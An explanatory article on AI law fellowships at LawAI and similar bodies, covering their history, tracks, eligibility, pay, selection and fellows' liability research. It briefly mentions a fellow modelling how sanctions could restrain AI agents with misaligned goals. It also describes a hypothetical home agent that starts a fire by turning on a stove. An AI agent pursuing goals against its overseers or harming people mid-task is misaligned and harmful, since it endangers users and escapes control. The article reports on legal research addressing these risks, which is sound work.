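# Legal research fellowships on AI law and governance

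## What is a legal research fellowship on AI, and how did these programmes begin?

A legal research fellowship on AI is a paid, fixed-term post in which a law student, practising lawyer or legal academic researches how the law should deal with advanced artificial intelligence, under a mentor's guidance. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank with hubs in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, UK, offered its first fellowships in 2020, under an earlier name.

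Julius Hattingh held a legal research fellowship at LawAI in the summer of 2025. Hattingh had practised technology and intellectual property law in New Zealand for four years, had just finished a master's degree at Yale Law School and would begin a doctorate there later that year, according to LawAI's profile page *Julius Hattingh*. Hattingh joined Legal Frontiers, the LawAI team that develops new legal ideas rather than applying existing law. Fellows that summer had a research mentor and help with career planning, and could spend a week together in Washington or Cambridge, where the year's speakers included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report also lists an article by Hattingh on AI transparency rules and trade secrets among the team's featured publications.

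Fellows work much like other junior researchers. LawAI's 2027 call for applications, *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*, requires ten weeks of full-time work. Some fellows write one long piece, such as a report or journal article, while others contribute to several projects led by LawAI's staff. All attend team meetings, comment on one another's work and occasionally present their research. On the US track, fellows settle the topic with a mentor and have wide discretion over the form; LawAI's *Summer Fellowship (US)* gives a law review article or a policy brief as examples. Some of the work is never made public. When a commenter asked in 2024 whether there would be a compendium of fellows' work, LawAI replied that fellows might also write internal papers or private pieces for particular readers. A list of publications therefore undercounts what fellows do, by an amount outsiders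 cannot determine.

### The vocabulary of legal training

The biography of Alexandra Jumper, a former fellow on the US track, includes most of the terms a reader new to American law needs. Jumper has a JD (Juris Doctor) from Harvard. A JD is the three-year graduate degree that most American lawyers earn before taking the bar examination. As a student, she served on the *Harvard Law Review*. Law reviews are scholarly journals that law students edit, and they publish much of American legal scholarship. Jumper also clerked for two federal judges in Washington. A clerk, usually a recent graduate, spends a year or two researching cases for a judge and helping to draft opinions. Before joining LawAI, she also worked at a law firm and in the State Department's legal office.

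Hattingh's Yale degree was an LLM (Master of Laws), typically a one-year course for people who already hold a law degree. Many foreign lawyers take one in the United States. The JSD is a research doctorate in law. A think tank researches policy and tries to inform the people who make it. LawAI, for example, drafts model legislation and briefs legislative staff, which a university law faculty would do only occasionally.

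Some fellows have shorter records than Jumper. According to LawAI's profile page, Legal Frontiers fellow William Dinneen had finished only the first year of a JD at Stanford, but had been a research data scientist before law school.

### How the post differs from its neighbours

American law students more often spend a free summer as summer associates at a law firm, working for the firm's clients in the hope of a permanent offer. Law360's *Summer Associates Remain On The Fence About AI In Law* reported a survey in which 80% of summer associates had used AI tools at their firms, and the students found them helpful for research and drafting. A research fellow may well use the same tools, but studies AI itself, and the research doesn't have to serve a client's case.

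Like a research fellow, a judge's clerk spends the day reading law and writing. But a clerk helps the judge decide the disputes that reach the court under existing law, while a fellow can choose a question that no court has faced and argue that the law should change.

Legal research fellowships on AI are most likely to be confused with fellowships in legal technology, which often have "AI" in the title. WashU Law's *AI Fellowship Program*, at Washington University in St. Louis, gives its students hands-on experience with AI and legal technology for three to five hours a week during the academic year. Fellows write newsletter items and blog posts, help prepare continuing education courses for practising lawyers and keep in touch with alumni in the industry. The benefits include publication, contact with faculty and public recognition, but not a stipend. The subjects overlap, since a WashU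 fellow may write about technology policy or look for course topics in AI regulation. The two kinds of fellowship differ mainly in how much time fellows spend and what they produce. A fellow who works full-time for ten weeks under a mentor can produce a piece of original legal research, which a student working three hours a week between classes will seldom do.

### Why AI policy needs lawyers

AI policy needs lawyers because a government that has chosen a precaution still has to find out whether the law allows it to impose it. This need is not obvious, since the hard questions seem to be technical ones about what AI systems can do and which precautions would work.

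Much of the work is establishing what existing law allows. In its 2024 call for fellows, LawAI asked what powers US agencies have to regulate transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on society comparable to those of the industrial revolution, and what might stop them from using those powers. It listed the major questions doctrine as one obstacle. Under this doctrine, US courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic or political significance. An agency that relied on an old, general statute to control AI developers could lose in court on this ground, even if its rule was sensible.

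New rules also have to survive in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction and can also limit the government's power to compel speech. A developer might invoke it against a duty to publish information about a model, or against a restriction on releasing one. The questions in the 2024 call included which governance proposals would best withstand such a challenge, and whether legislatures could adjust their drafts beforehand. Answering them takes legal expertise, because two bills with the same purpose can fare differently in court depending on their wording.

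Somebody also has to interpret the statutes already in force. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals, which are introductory paragraphs explaining the law's purposes. Some of its duties fall on providers of what it calls general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Both these providers and the regulator need to know what the Act requires providers to do.

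In 2025, LawAI's permanent staff published a legal analysis that required no opinion about AI. Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the staff concluded that the proposal raised significant problems under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators strike from such a bill provisions with no more than an incidental connection to the budget.

None of this establishes which risks deserve a government's attention. LawAI, then called the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), recognised this limit in its annual report for 2022, which set out six steps from research to reduced risk. The project saw its own advantage mainly in the fourth step, which was to list the actions open to important actors, judge which would help and determine which the law permits or requires. The earlier steps start from concrete risk scenarios, and if those are wrong, careful legal work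 will address the wrong question. The project wanted to work closely with other organisations on these steps.

The same report gives a practical reason for training people. Early in 2022, LPP advertised four posts for senior researchers, received 79 applications and hired one person, Matthijs Maas. Many applicants were highly qualified, but most were very new to the project's priorities. Maas was already familiar with them from his summer fellowship the year before.

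### From a student group to a think tank

The organisation's documents differ by a year on when it began. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) launch announcement of 30 August 2020 traces the idea to autumn 2018 and the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. LawAI's current account of itself, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, doesn't mention effective altruism. It begins in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at the law school and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, whom the older documents call Jonas Schuett. The two dates are compatible if the idea came in 2018 and the organisation a year later, and the 2022 report dates LPP's start to late 2019. The earlier account is more trustworthy on the origin of the idea, because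 the founders wrote it within two years of the events.

The Legal Priorities Project ran its first fellowship in the summer of 2020, before its public launch. According to its later review of its programmes, 72 people applied and six took part. AI was then one subject among several. The founders wanted to establish "legal priorities research" as a field in which scholars would first identify the problems most worth working on and then work on them. Their choice of problems drew heavily on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. The launch announcement listed advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. In its full research agenda, published in January 2021, the project dropped climate change from the main areas, added research about research,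 and left space governance and animal law for later.

The second fellowship, in 2021, was equally broad. Fifteen fellows, chosen from 148 applicants, spent eight to ten weeks mostly on topics they had proposed themselves. Marta Kartawik studied the economic regulation of AI, including the role competition agencies might play. José Villalobos examined whether lawsuits could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Daniel Bertram worked on legal frameworks for extreme climate change, which was later due to become a chapter of the research agenda. Colin Bradley placed two fellowship projects in leading law reviews, including one that had little to do with AI, on how the US Constitution requires states to count people when they apportion seats. In 2022 the project turned to a one-week Summer Institute in Oxford for 35 students and recent graduates,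 and its records list no research fellowship for that year.

LPP turned to AI in its annual report for 2022, published in May 2023. It now expected transformative AI much sooner than before, a change it said it had not foreseen two and a half years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made policymakers and legal academics more willing to take AI seriously. Researchers had also begun to agree on measures that seemed worthwhile, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power, which gave lawyers something specific to work on.

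Another reason, according to the annual report, was that academics and policymakers had been less receptive to work presented as longtermist since the collapse of FTX in November 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent donor to effective altruist causes. Its Future Fund had been a large funder of LPP, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Institute for Law and AI*. LPP also expected diminishing returns from further research on the general legal protection of future generations, where it thought it had already made its case.

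LawAI now gives a simpler account, in which the founders explored other fields, became convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of the time, and saw a gap in rigorous research on it. There is no reason to doubt this, and AI had headed the list of subjects since 2020. But the fuller 2022 report shows that the loss of sympathy for longtermism was also a factor.

The shorter timelines explain the attention to US law. If transformative AI was coming soon, an American company would probably build it, so American law would matter most. The report named the major questions doctrine and the First Amendment among the subjects to investigate, and both reappeared in the 2024 call for fellows. LPP also promised more reports and primers, because academic journals were too slow for the pace it now expected.

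LPP changed the fellowship accordingly. It planned to take five to ten people and have them work mainly on topics that its staff and partner organisations had defined, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the results. The call for that summer, Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), was for research on how law could reduce existential risks from AI. Topics such as the climate or the apportionment of seats would have been outside its scope.

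The organisation took its new name the following winter. An EA Forum post about it from 28 November 2023 still links to LPP's old website. On 7 February 2024 the organisation advertised its next summer fellowship as "LawAI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project)", so the change became public by that date, probably within the previous ten weeks. The American corporation behind the think tank kept the old name for longer, and its tax filings up to 2024 appear under that name in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*.

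## Which programmes exist, whom do they admit and what do they pay?

By late 2026, LawAI offered lawyers three ways into AI policy: a four-day gathering, a ten-week fellowship and a one-year job. Several other organisations run AI governance fellowships that accept lawyers, though most of their fellows do not work on law.

### From four days to a year at LawAI

The Summer Institute on Law and AI is a short conference that doesn't require participants to produce research. LawAI scheduled the 2026 meeting from the evening of 15 July to the morning of 18 July in Warrenton, Virginia, and planned for about 90 US lawyers, law students and academics, according to its *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*. It offered to pay for their flights, rooms and meals. The topics included liability and insurance, the regulation of computing power and the role of existing institutions, and participants could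 give short talks on their own papers. A practising lawyer could attend by missing two or three days of work instead of ten weeks. For people interested in EU law, LawAI held a similar four-day meeting in 2025, the Cambridge Forum on Law and AI.

LawAI has run its seasonal fellowship twice a year since early 2026, when it added a winter round. In summer 2027 the US and Legal Frontiers tracks run from 14 June to 20 August, and the EU Law track runs from 28 June to 3 September. The winter EU Law fellowship runs from 1 February to 9 April 2027. Winter fellows can leave after eight weeks, or apply to stay for up to five more without a mentor, which should help people fitting the fellowship around a degree or a job.

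LawAI expects US fellows to spend the summer in Washington and EU Law fellows to spend it in Cambridge. It considers remote work on these tracks only for a compelling reason, such as family commitments. Legal Frontiers fellows work remotely by default and can ask for a place in either office. The fellows' week together is in Washington for the US and Legal Frontiers tracks and in Cambridge for the EU Law track.

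LawAI employs Research Scholars for one year. *Research Scholar 2026* lists a salary of $100,000 to $140,000, or $125,000 to $175,000 for a Senior Research Scholar. Scholars write their own papers and policy reports and prepare legal analyses requested by governments, international organisations and companies. Some also supervise seasonal fellows. In 2026 LawAI offered these posts only in US and EU law. EU law scholars cannot have other professional commitments during the year, because outside partners sometimes need an answer quickly. LawAI intends the year as preparation for other work in the field and directs people who want to stay longer to its permanent vacancies.

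LawAI doesn't require anyone to take its three programmes in order. Alexandra Jumper, a former State Department lawyer, went from the US seasonal fellowship to a one-year Research Scholar post, but a lawyer with the right experience can apply for that post directly.

LawAI's job titles are easy to confuse. A "Research Fellow" or "Senior Research Fellow" with no season in the title holds a long-term staff job, which LawAI distinguishes from its ten-week fellowships and one-year scholar posts. Charlie Bullock, for example, is a Senior Research Fellow, so his articles on the preemption of state AI laws (their displacement by federal law) are staff work. LawAI's *Academic Fellowship* describes a two-year post for future law professors that pays $130,000 a year.

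### Other fellowships that take lawyers

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs three-month fellowships in Washington and London. Its next Washington fellows will work in person from 18 January to 9 April 2027 for a stipend of $21,000, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. The London fellowship runs on the same dates. Fellows on its Applied Track work on projects other than traditional research. In summer 2026, some of these projects came from outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. GovAI recommends its separate Research Track to people who want to do policy research, and that track would suit most lawyers who hope to write legal analysis.

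The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focuses more on practical policy skills. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* is for professionals from varied backgrounds and runs from 22 February to 14 May. Fellows all spend roughly the first two weeks in Washington, and can work there, in London or remotely for the rest. Students aren't excluded, as IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes Michael Endrias, a JD candidate at Howard University who studies AI governance and privacy law.

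ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge, UK, admits both technical researchers and people who work on policy. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 fellows, at least two of whom are trained lawyers. Darryl Slabe, who has worked in corporate law and criminal prosecution, studied when a company should be criminally liable for developing or deploying dangerous AI. Prakriti Bandhan, who qualified as a lawyer in India, worked on how AI companies should decide which risks are acceptable under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes Eugene Kim, a lawyer and engineer who built a test of whether AI systems comply with the Fair Housing Act, the US law against discrimination in housing. All three worked alongside people studying subjects such as the internal workings of language models or Chinese industrial policy, whereas a LawAI fellow's colleagues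 are mostly lawyers.

Lawyers are rarer still at RegLab, a Stanford group that works with government agencies. Its 2026 Summer Institute had eleven members, including one JD student, according to RegLab (2026). The rest were undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students, and the cohort's fields ranged from computer science and mathematics to law. Despite its name, the institute resembles a LawAI fellowship more than LawAI's Summer Institute, because its members spend the summer on research projects.

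Some people take more than one of these fellowships. Bandhan was a winter fellow on LawAI's EU Law track before joining ERA. Calvin Duff, a former British diplomat, held a winter fellowship at GovAI and then became a senior fellow at IAPS. Adding up all the programmes' cohorts would therefore overstate how many people they have trained.

The Vista Institute for AI Policy has run a programme called "National Security Law and AI". Patrick Fitz, a 2025 ERA fellow, listed it in his ERA biography among his activities that summer. He has a degree in international affairs, so the programme evidently didn't require a law degree. It was probably part-time, since he was teaching on another course at the same time.

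Loevy + Loevy's *AI Fellow* (2025) is a two-year litigation job at a civil rights law firm in Chicago. The fellow represents writers, artists and other creators in copyright and similar cases against AI companies, which includes questioning witnesses under oath, drafting briefs and helping at trial. Applicants need a JD and at least one to two years of legal experience, which can include a clerkship. The firm pays $110,000 a year plus bonuses, and many of its fellows in other practice areas have stayed on afterwards. The post would suit someone who prefers arguing cases to proposing changes to the law.

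| Host | Programme | Length | Place | Whom it admits | Pay | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI | Summer Institute 2026 | Four days | Warrenton, Virginia | US lawyers, law students and academics | Travel, rooms and meals | None; short talks optional |
| LawAI | Summer Fellowship (US) 2027 | Ten weeks | Washington | People with US legal study or comparable experience | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for relocating | Article, report or policy brief, or help with staff projects |
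| LawAI | Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law) 2027 | Ten weeks | Cambridge, UK | People with a background in law | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for relocating | Article or report, or help with staff projects |
| LawAI | Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers) 2027 | Ten weeks | Remote by default | Mostly lawyers, with some people from other fields | $1,800 a week in the US; £1,000 in the EU or UK | Article or report, or help with staff projects |
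| LawAI | Research Scholar 2026 | One year | Cambridge, UK, or remote | People with a legal background, usually with a graduate degree | $100,000–$140,000; senior scholars $125,000–$175,000 | Papers, policy reports and legal advice |
| GovAI | DC Winter Fellowship 2027 | Three months | Washington | People with the right to work in the US | $21,000, plus travel support | AI governance work |
| GovAI | UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track | Three months | London | People from a wide range of backgrounds | £12,000 | A project other than traditional research |
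| IAPS | AI Policy Fellowship, spring 2027 | Three months | Washington, London or remote | Professionals from varied backgrounds | $18,000; senior fellows $24,000 | Practical policy work |
| Loevy + Loevy | AI Fellow | Two years | Chicago | People with a JD and one to two years of experience | $110,000 a year, plus bonuses | Lawsuits against AI companies |

### Who can apply to LawAI

The US track has the strictest legal requirement. Applicants must show a strong understanding of the legal principles that apply to AI regulation in the United States, through formal US legal study or comparable professional experience. But LawAI gives an "incoming 1L" as an example, meaning someone about to start the first year of a JD. A student who starts in autumn 2027 won't have attended any classes when the fellowship begins in June, so LawAI either applies the requirement loosely to students or expects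 them to have learned some law in other ways. In its FAQ, LawAI asks only for prior US legal experience through study or work. A lawyer who has trained and practised entirely in another country would probably do better on a different track.

Applicants to the EU Law track need a background in law. LawAI treats knowledge of EU law as desirable but not required, and accepts people who studied elsewhere or can't practise in the EU. Bandhan, for example, has an Indian qualification and a Cambridge LLM in technology and intellectual property law. Law is an undergraduate degree in much of Europe, and the track also takes exceptional final-year students.

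Legal Frontiers is the only track open to people with no legal training. Most of those it accepts have a strong legal background and know US, EU or UK law in depth. But LawAI also takes exceptional people from fields such as computer science, economics, history or philosophy if they can explain how their research would help shape law and policy for advanced AI. Henry Thompson, an economist with a doctorate from George Mason University, used his fellowship to model how budgets and government sanctions might restrain AI agents whose goals differ from ours. Fellows who want to do technical research have to find a qualified supervisor outside LawAI, presumably because its staff are mostly lawyers.

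LawAI doesn't ask for experience in AI research on any track, but it does require fluent English and full-time work. It may adjust the dates in exceptional cases. On the US track, it favours law students who can attend in person in Washington.

LawAI's visa support for foreign applicants differs between the UK and the US. For the EU Law track, it seeks a UK visa through a sponsoring partner and pays both the application fee and the UK's health surcharge for visa holders. If the British government refuses the visa, the fellow can take part remotely. For the US track, LawAI promises only to make every reasonable effort to help, and a fellow without valid permission can't take up the place in Washington. GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for its Washington fellowship.

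### How LawAI chooses its fellows

Selection for summer 2027 has four steps on every track. The first is a form due by 29 January 2027, which LawAI expects to take about 20 minutes, or up to 30 for the EU Law track. Applicants can apply to several tracks, using a separate form for each. The EU Law team reads applications as they arrive and encourages people to apply early.

The next stage is a recorded interview, which applicants complete in their own time without an interviewer. It lasts about 20 minutes on the US and Legal Frontiers tracks and 30 on the EU Law track. LawAI wants to learn how applicants think about the development of AI and what it will mean for society, law and policy. The EU Law team also asks about their motivation and past research.

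Applicants who advance speak to a member of the research staff about their interests, their goals and whether the programme suits them, and can ask questions. The interview lasts 45 minutes on the US track, 30 to 45 on Legal Frontiers and 30 on EU Law. LawAI calls it a "project interview" on the US track and a "research interview" on the other two. For 2027 it has also dropped the word "research" from the US fellowship's name. The change fits a track where fellows may write a policy brief instead of a scholarly article.

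LawAI aims to give applicants its decision by mid-March for the US track and by the end of March for the others. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback.

The whole process takes a seasonal applicant about an hour and a half at most, not counting preparation. Applicants for Research Scholar positions go through a more demanding process, with a 15-minute screening call, a test of about two hours that imitates the work, several interviews and reference checks. The difference makes sense, since LawAI commits to a scholar for a year. But LawAI doesn't test seasonal applicants on legal research, so it has to judge them on what they have done before and how they talk about AI.

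LawAI tells applicants to the EU Law track that it may use AI tools to support the review of applications at any stage, and that a member of its team makes every decision, including whether an application goes forward. In the notice for the winter 2027 fellowship, which closed in October 2026, LawAI mentioned using AI only in the initial screening. The summer calls for the US and Legal Frontiers tracks contain no such notice. The promise of a human decision is worth having, but its value depends on how LawAI uses the tools. A reviewer who sees an AI summary or score before opening an application may well give it less attention if the tool has marked it down. LawAI doesn't explain in either notice whether its tools produce scores.

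Familiarity with the organisation's ideas has helped applicants in the past. People with little or no previous exposure to longtermism, which then guided the Legal Priorities Project's work, made up 402 of the 473 applicants to its 2022 Summer Institute but only 14 of the 35 participants. About 3% of these newcomers got in, compared with 30% of everyone else. Those who knew the subject may simply have written better applications, so the gap doesn't prove that the selectors favoured people who already agreed with them. The figures also date from before LawAI narrowed its work to AI. Still, LawAI now interviews every candidate who reaches the second step about their view of AI's development, and candidates who have thought about the question for a year will usually answer it better than those who are new to it.

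### What the fellowships pay

A US fellow who moves to Washington for the summer of 2027 will receive $30,000, which includes $2,000 a week for ten weeks and $10,000 for relocation and housing. An EU Law fellow who moves to Cambridge will receive £17,000, which includes £1,000 a week for ten weeks and £7,000 for relocation. Fellows don't have to submit receipts for the relocation money, but LawAI treats it as taxable income. Fellows who already live in the fellowship's city get only the weekly payments, which total $20,000 or £10,000.

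Legal Frontiers pays fellows in the United States $18,000 for ten weeks and fellows in the EU or UK £10,000. Fellows who work from one of the offices may get more. LawAI can also raise the weekly rate on any track for people with exceptional experience.

Pay was less predictable the year before. LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* paid $1,500 to $2,400 a week, depending on the programme, the fellow's seniority and whether they worked remotely. The total over ten weeks was $15,000 to $24,000, excluding any help with housing.

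LawAI's weekly rates are close to those of similar fellowships. GovAI pays $21,000 for twelve weeks in Washington, or $1,750 a week, and £12,000 for twelve weeks in London, or £1,000 a week. IAPS pays its fellows the equivalent of $1,500 a week and its senior fellows $2,000. But LawAI's relocation payments are comparatively large. A US LawAI fellow who relocates receives more for ten weeks than an IAPS senior fellow does for twelve, although part of the money will go towards rent.

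Large law firms pay far more. In June 2026 the New York firm Milbank raised the salary of its newest associates, or junior lawyers, to $235,000 from 1 July and applied the increase to its summer associates, according to a memo to staff, *2026 Salary Announcement* (Edelman, 2026). At that rate, a student earns about $4,500 a week, or $45,200 for ten weeks. Cravath, Swaine & Moore, another leading New York firm, raised its associates' pay in November, and *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate* (Henderson, 2026) describes $235,000 as the new market rate for first-year lawyers at major firms. Students who join these firms in the summer of 2027 can probably expect about the same pay.

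Some firms pay less. Median pay for students who had finished their second year of law school was $3,850 a week in 2025, and $4,100 at firms with more than 700 lawyers, according to the *2025 U.S. Associate Salary Survey* (2025) from NALP, an American association for legal careers. Ten weeks at the overall median would come to $38,500.

Weekly pay is the fairest comparison, because much of the relocation money will go on a summer's rent. A US fellow earns $2,000 a week, a little over half of NALP's median and less than half of Milbank's rate. Over ten weeks, a student who chooses LawAI instead of a firm like Milbank gives up about $25,000, or about $15,000 if the relocation payment counts as income. The student may also lose the chance of a permanent offer from the firm, which could matter more than the summer's pay. These losses are smaller for students who do the fellowship after their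 first year, because they can spend the second of the JD's two summers at a firm.

Lawyers at firms such as Milbank and Cravath give up more pay. An associate from the class of 2022 earns $320,000 on Milbank's scale, while even a Senior Research Scholar at LawAI normally earns no more than $175,000. The firms also pay bonuses, and Cravath's year-end bonus alone ranges from $15,000 to $115,000, according to Henderson. But few lawyers work at such firms, and for others the one-year post isn't badly paid. Its salary starts only $10,000 below what Loevy + Loevy pays its AI Fellow before bonuses, and it includes health insurance in countries without a national health service, a pension contribution and a recommended five weeks of paid leave.

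US fellows are paid $2,000 a week, which would come to $104,000 over a full year, roughly what the lowest-paid Research Scholars earn. A fellow who becomes a scholar may therefore get little increase in weekly pay at first, but will have a year's income and benefits.

### How hard it is to get in

The Legal Priorities Project accepted 8% of the applicants to its first fellowship, in 2020, and 10% the following year.

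LawAI received 638 applications in 2024 and 6,089 in 2025, according to its annual report. Of the 2025 applications, 4,971 were for the summer fellowship. The other 1,118 were presumably for the first winter fellowship, which began early in 2026.

LawAI received 6,089 fellowship applications, 9.5 times the 638 it received in 2024. Of these, 4,971 were for the summer fellowship, 7.8 times the 2024 figure. The summer figure is the better guide to interest in the programme, because LawAI had no winter fellowship in 2024. The report gives the summer growth as "a 6.8x increase", apparently because it subtracts the original 638 applications before dividing. Its "9.5x" figure for all applications includes them.

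Not all of this growth means stronger competition. Someone who applies to three tracks submits three forms, so there may be far fewer applicants than applications. The form is also short, and LawAI urges people who doubt their qualifications to apply anyway. That is sensible advice for a hesitant student, but it also attracts people with little chance of a place.

Between 2020 and 2021 the number of applicants doubled, but the number from the world's top 20 law schools fell from about 45 (63% of the total) to 36 (24%). Law school rank is a crude measure of ability, and a wider pool may contain excellent people whom the first call didn't reach. Still, the number of serious rivals has probably risen less than the size of the pool, which grew ninefold from 638 to 6,089.

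LawAI still seems to want more good candidates, despite receiving thousands of applications. It pays eligible people $1,000 for referring someone it accepts as a seasonal fellow, and $5,000 for a successful referral to a Research Scholar post. It would have little reason to pay for referrals if it were confident that the best people were already applying.

The number of applications explains the interest in AI tools. At ten minutes each, the 4,971 summer applications of 2025 would take one person more than 800 hours to read, or about 20 working weeks. LawAI had 28 staff at the end of that year, many of them researchers with other work.

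The annual report calls the summer fellowship "highly-selective", which is almost certainly true given the large number of applications. But any acceptance rate for 2025 or 2026 would be a guess, because the report doesn't give the number of fellows in 2025 and LawAI's list of 2026 cohorts, divided by season and track, doesn't include totals. The rates from 2020 and 2021 aren't a reliable guide because the programme was much smaller then.

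## What do fellows research about liability for harm caused by AI?

Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm. Fellows who study it mostly want to know whether the prospect of paying will make AI companies more careful. Thomas Dorsey, who is studying for a JD and a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard and Oxford, worked on this as a summer fellow on LawAI's US track. LawAI's *Thomas Dorsey* gives his subject as "partial liability and incentive alignment for A.I. firms" and lists no publication from the project. A firm is partially liable when it has to pay for only some of the harm it causes, for example because a statute caps the damages or another company shares the blame. It then has less reason to prevent the harm than the public would want.

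Anat Lior came to LawAI's winter fellowship with much more experience. She teaches law at Drexel University and has written three articles on liability insurance and AI, according to the university's *Anat Lior, JSD*. Outside LawAI, the ERA fellow Darryl Slabe studied criminal liability, under which a court punishes the company instead of ordering it to compensate a victim.

Much of the liability research that LawAI publishes comes from people outside these programmes. Gabriel Weil, its most prominent writer on the subject, is a professor at Touro University's law school and a "Non-Resident Senior Fellow" at LawAI (notice for a talk at Harvard College, 2026), which is not a seasonal fellowship. Cecil Abungu, who writes on negligence, is a LawAI research affiliate. Their work sets out the problems that a fellow such as Dorsey takes up.

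### The law that fellows work with

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The most general tort is negligence, and people harmed by AI increasingly rely on it, as Och notes in *Negligence & AI* (2026). The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused an injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness and that the link between the two is not too remote. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause.

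AI agents make it harder to decide which injuries a developer should have foreseen. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that runs a home's appliances and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The developer will argue that nobody could have predicted this, and the victim will argue that anyone could have predicted that a faulty agent might hurt someone. Both may be right, so the outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the harm.

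Abungu wants courts to use the broad description when they decide whether the developer owed a duty. He argues that developers often choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand and predict, and that they shouldn't escape liability because of that choice. He would still have courts look closely at the facts when they decide whether the developer was careless and whether the link to the injury was too remote, so a developer that took reasonable care could still win.

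Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of someone who blasts with dynamite and has to pay for injuries from the rubble however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. They haven't traditionally put writing software in that category, so applying the rule to advanced AI would extend the law considerably.

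Under product liability law, a manufacturer is strictly liable for harm from an item that differs from its intended design. When the complaint is about the design itself, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains, an influential 1998 restatement of the law has courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is more like a negligence test. Most complaints about an AI model will be about its design or its warnings, since every copy of the model is the same. Classifying AI as a product may therefore help plaintiffs less than the phrase "strict product liability" suggests.

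A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. A court can add punitive damages to punish and deter, but normally only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly.

### Lior's proposal for a duty to act on warning signs

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) starts from a California case in which a patient told his therapists that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. According to the essay, 29 US states now impose some duty to warn or protect, another 17 allow therapists to disclose such threats, and four have no such rule. LawAI republished the essay in April 2026, a few months after its first winter fellowship began, so it may have come out of Lior's fellowship.

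Lior asks whether an AI company should have a similar duty when it learns that a user is dangerous. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia over worrying conversations. Its staff discussed telling the authorities but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in which nine people died, including the attacker.

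A duty of this kind would let a court judge what the company's staff did with a warning, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product. It might also conflict less with confidentiality than the therapist's duty does, because AI companies owe their users less confidentiality. But even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a chatbot user who talks about violence often names no victim. A company with millions of users would report many harmless people if it reported every alarming conversation. Lior therefore favours limiting the duty to conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous.

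Lior acknowledges that if a company is liable only for warnings it has seen, it can reduce its liability by looking for fewer of them. She expects courts to reject deliberate blindness, and they may, but a plaintiff would have to show that the company chose not to look. The proposal also does little about harm that an AI system causes without a dangerous user.

### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

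A developer that expects to be held liable for accidents has a reason to spend money preventing them, up to the amount it expects to save. LawAI says this incentive can encourage, for example, the development of professional standards and safety procedures. But the incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company's assets.

In an illustrative case, a developer has $1 billion in assets and its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1/1,000 of $100 billion, or $100 million, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it costs less than that. But the developer can lose at most its $1 billion, so its expected liability is only $1 million. If the precaution costs $20 million, taking it leaves society $80 million better off but the developer $19 million worse off, so a developer that considers only its own money won't take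 it.

Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay more than it has. Strict liability makes the developer more likely to lose in court, but the most it can lose is still $1 billion. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. A company with $100 billion could pay for the whole loss in this example, but for only a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance can help by adding an insurer who can pay for the harm. Suppose the law requires the developer to buy $100 billion of cover. The precaution then saves the insurer $100 million in expected claims, and if the premium falls by that much, the developer will spend $20 million on the precaution. If insurers will sell only $10 billion of cover, the precaution saves $10 million in expected claims and $1 million in expected losses to the developer's own assets, so it is again too expensive.

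All this assumes that the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If the premium is the same either way, the developer saves nothing on it by being careful. Full cover could even make the developer less careful, because it would no longer risk its own $1 billion, an effect economists call moral hazard. An undated memo catalogued as LawAI research notes, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, suggests making developers pay the first part of any loss from each new model release, and perhaps 10 to 20% of the costs above that. It also suggests giving insurers the right to inspect a developer's safety work. The memo doesn't identify its author as a fellow.

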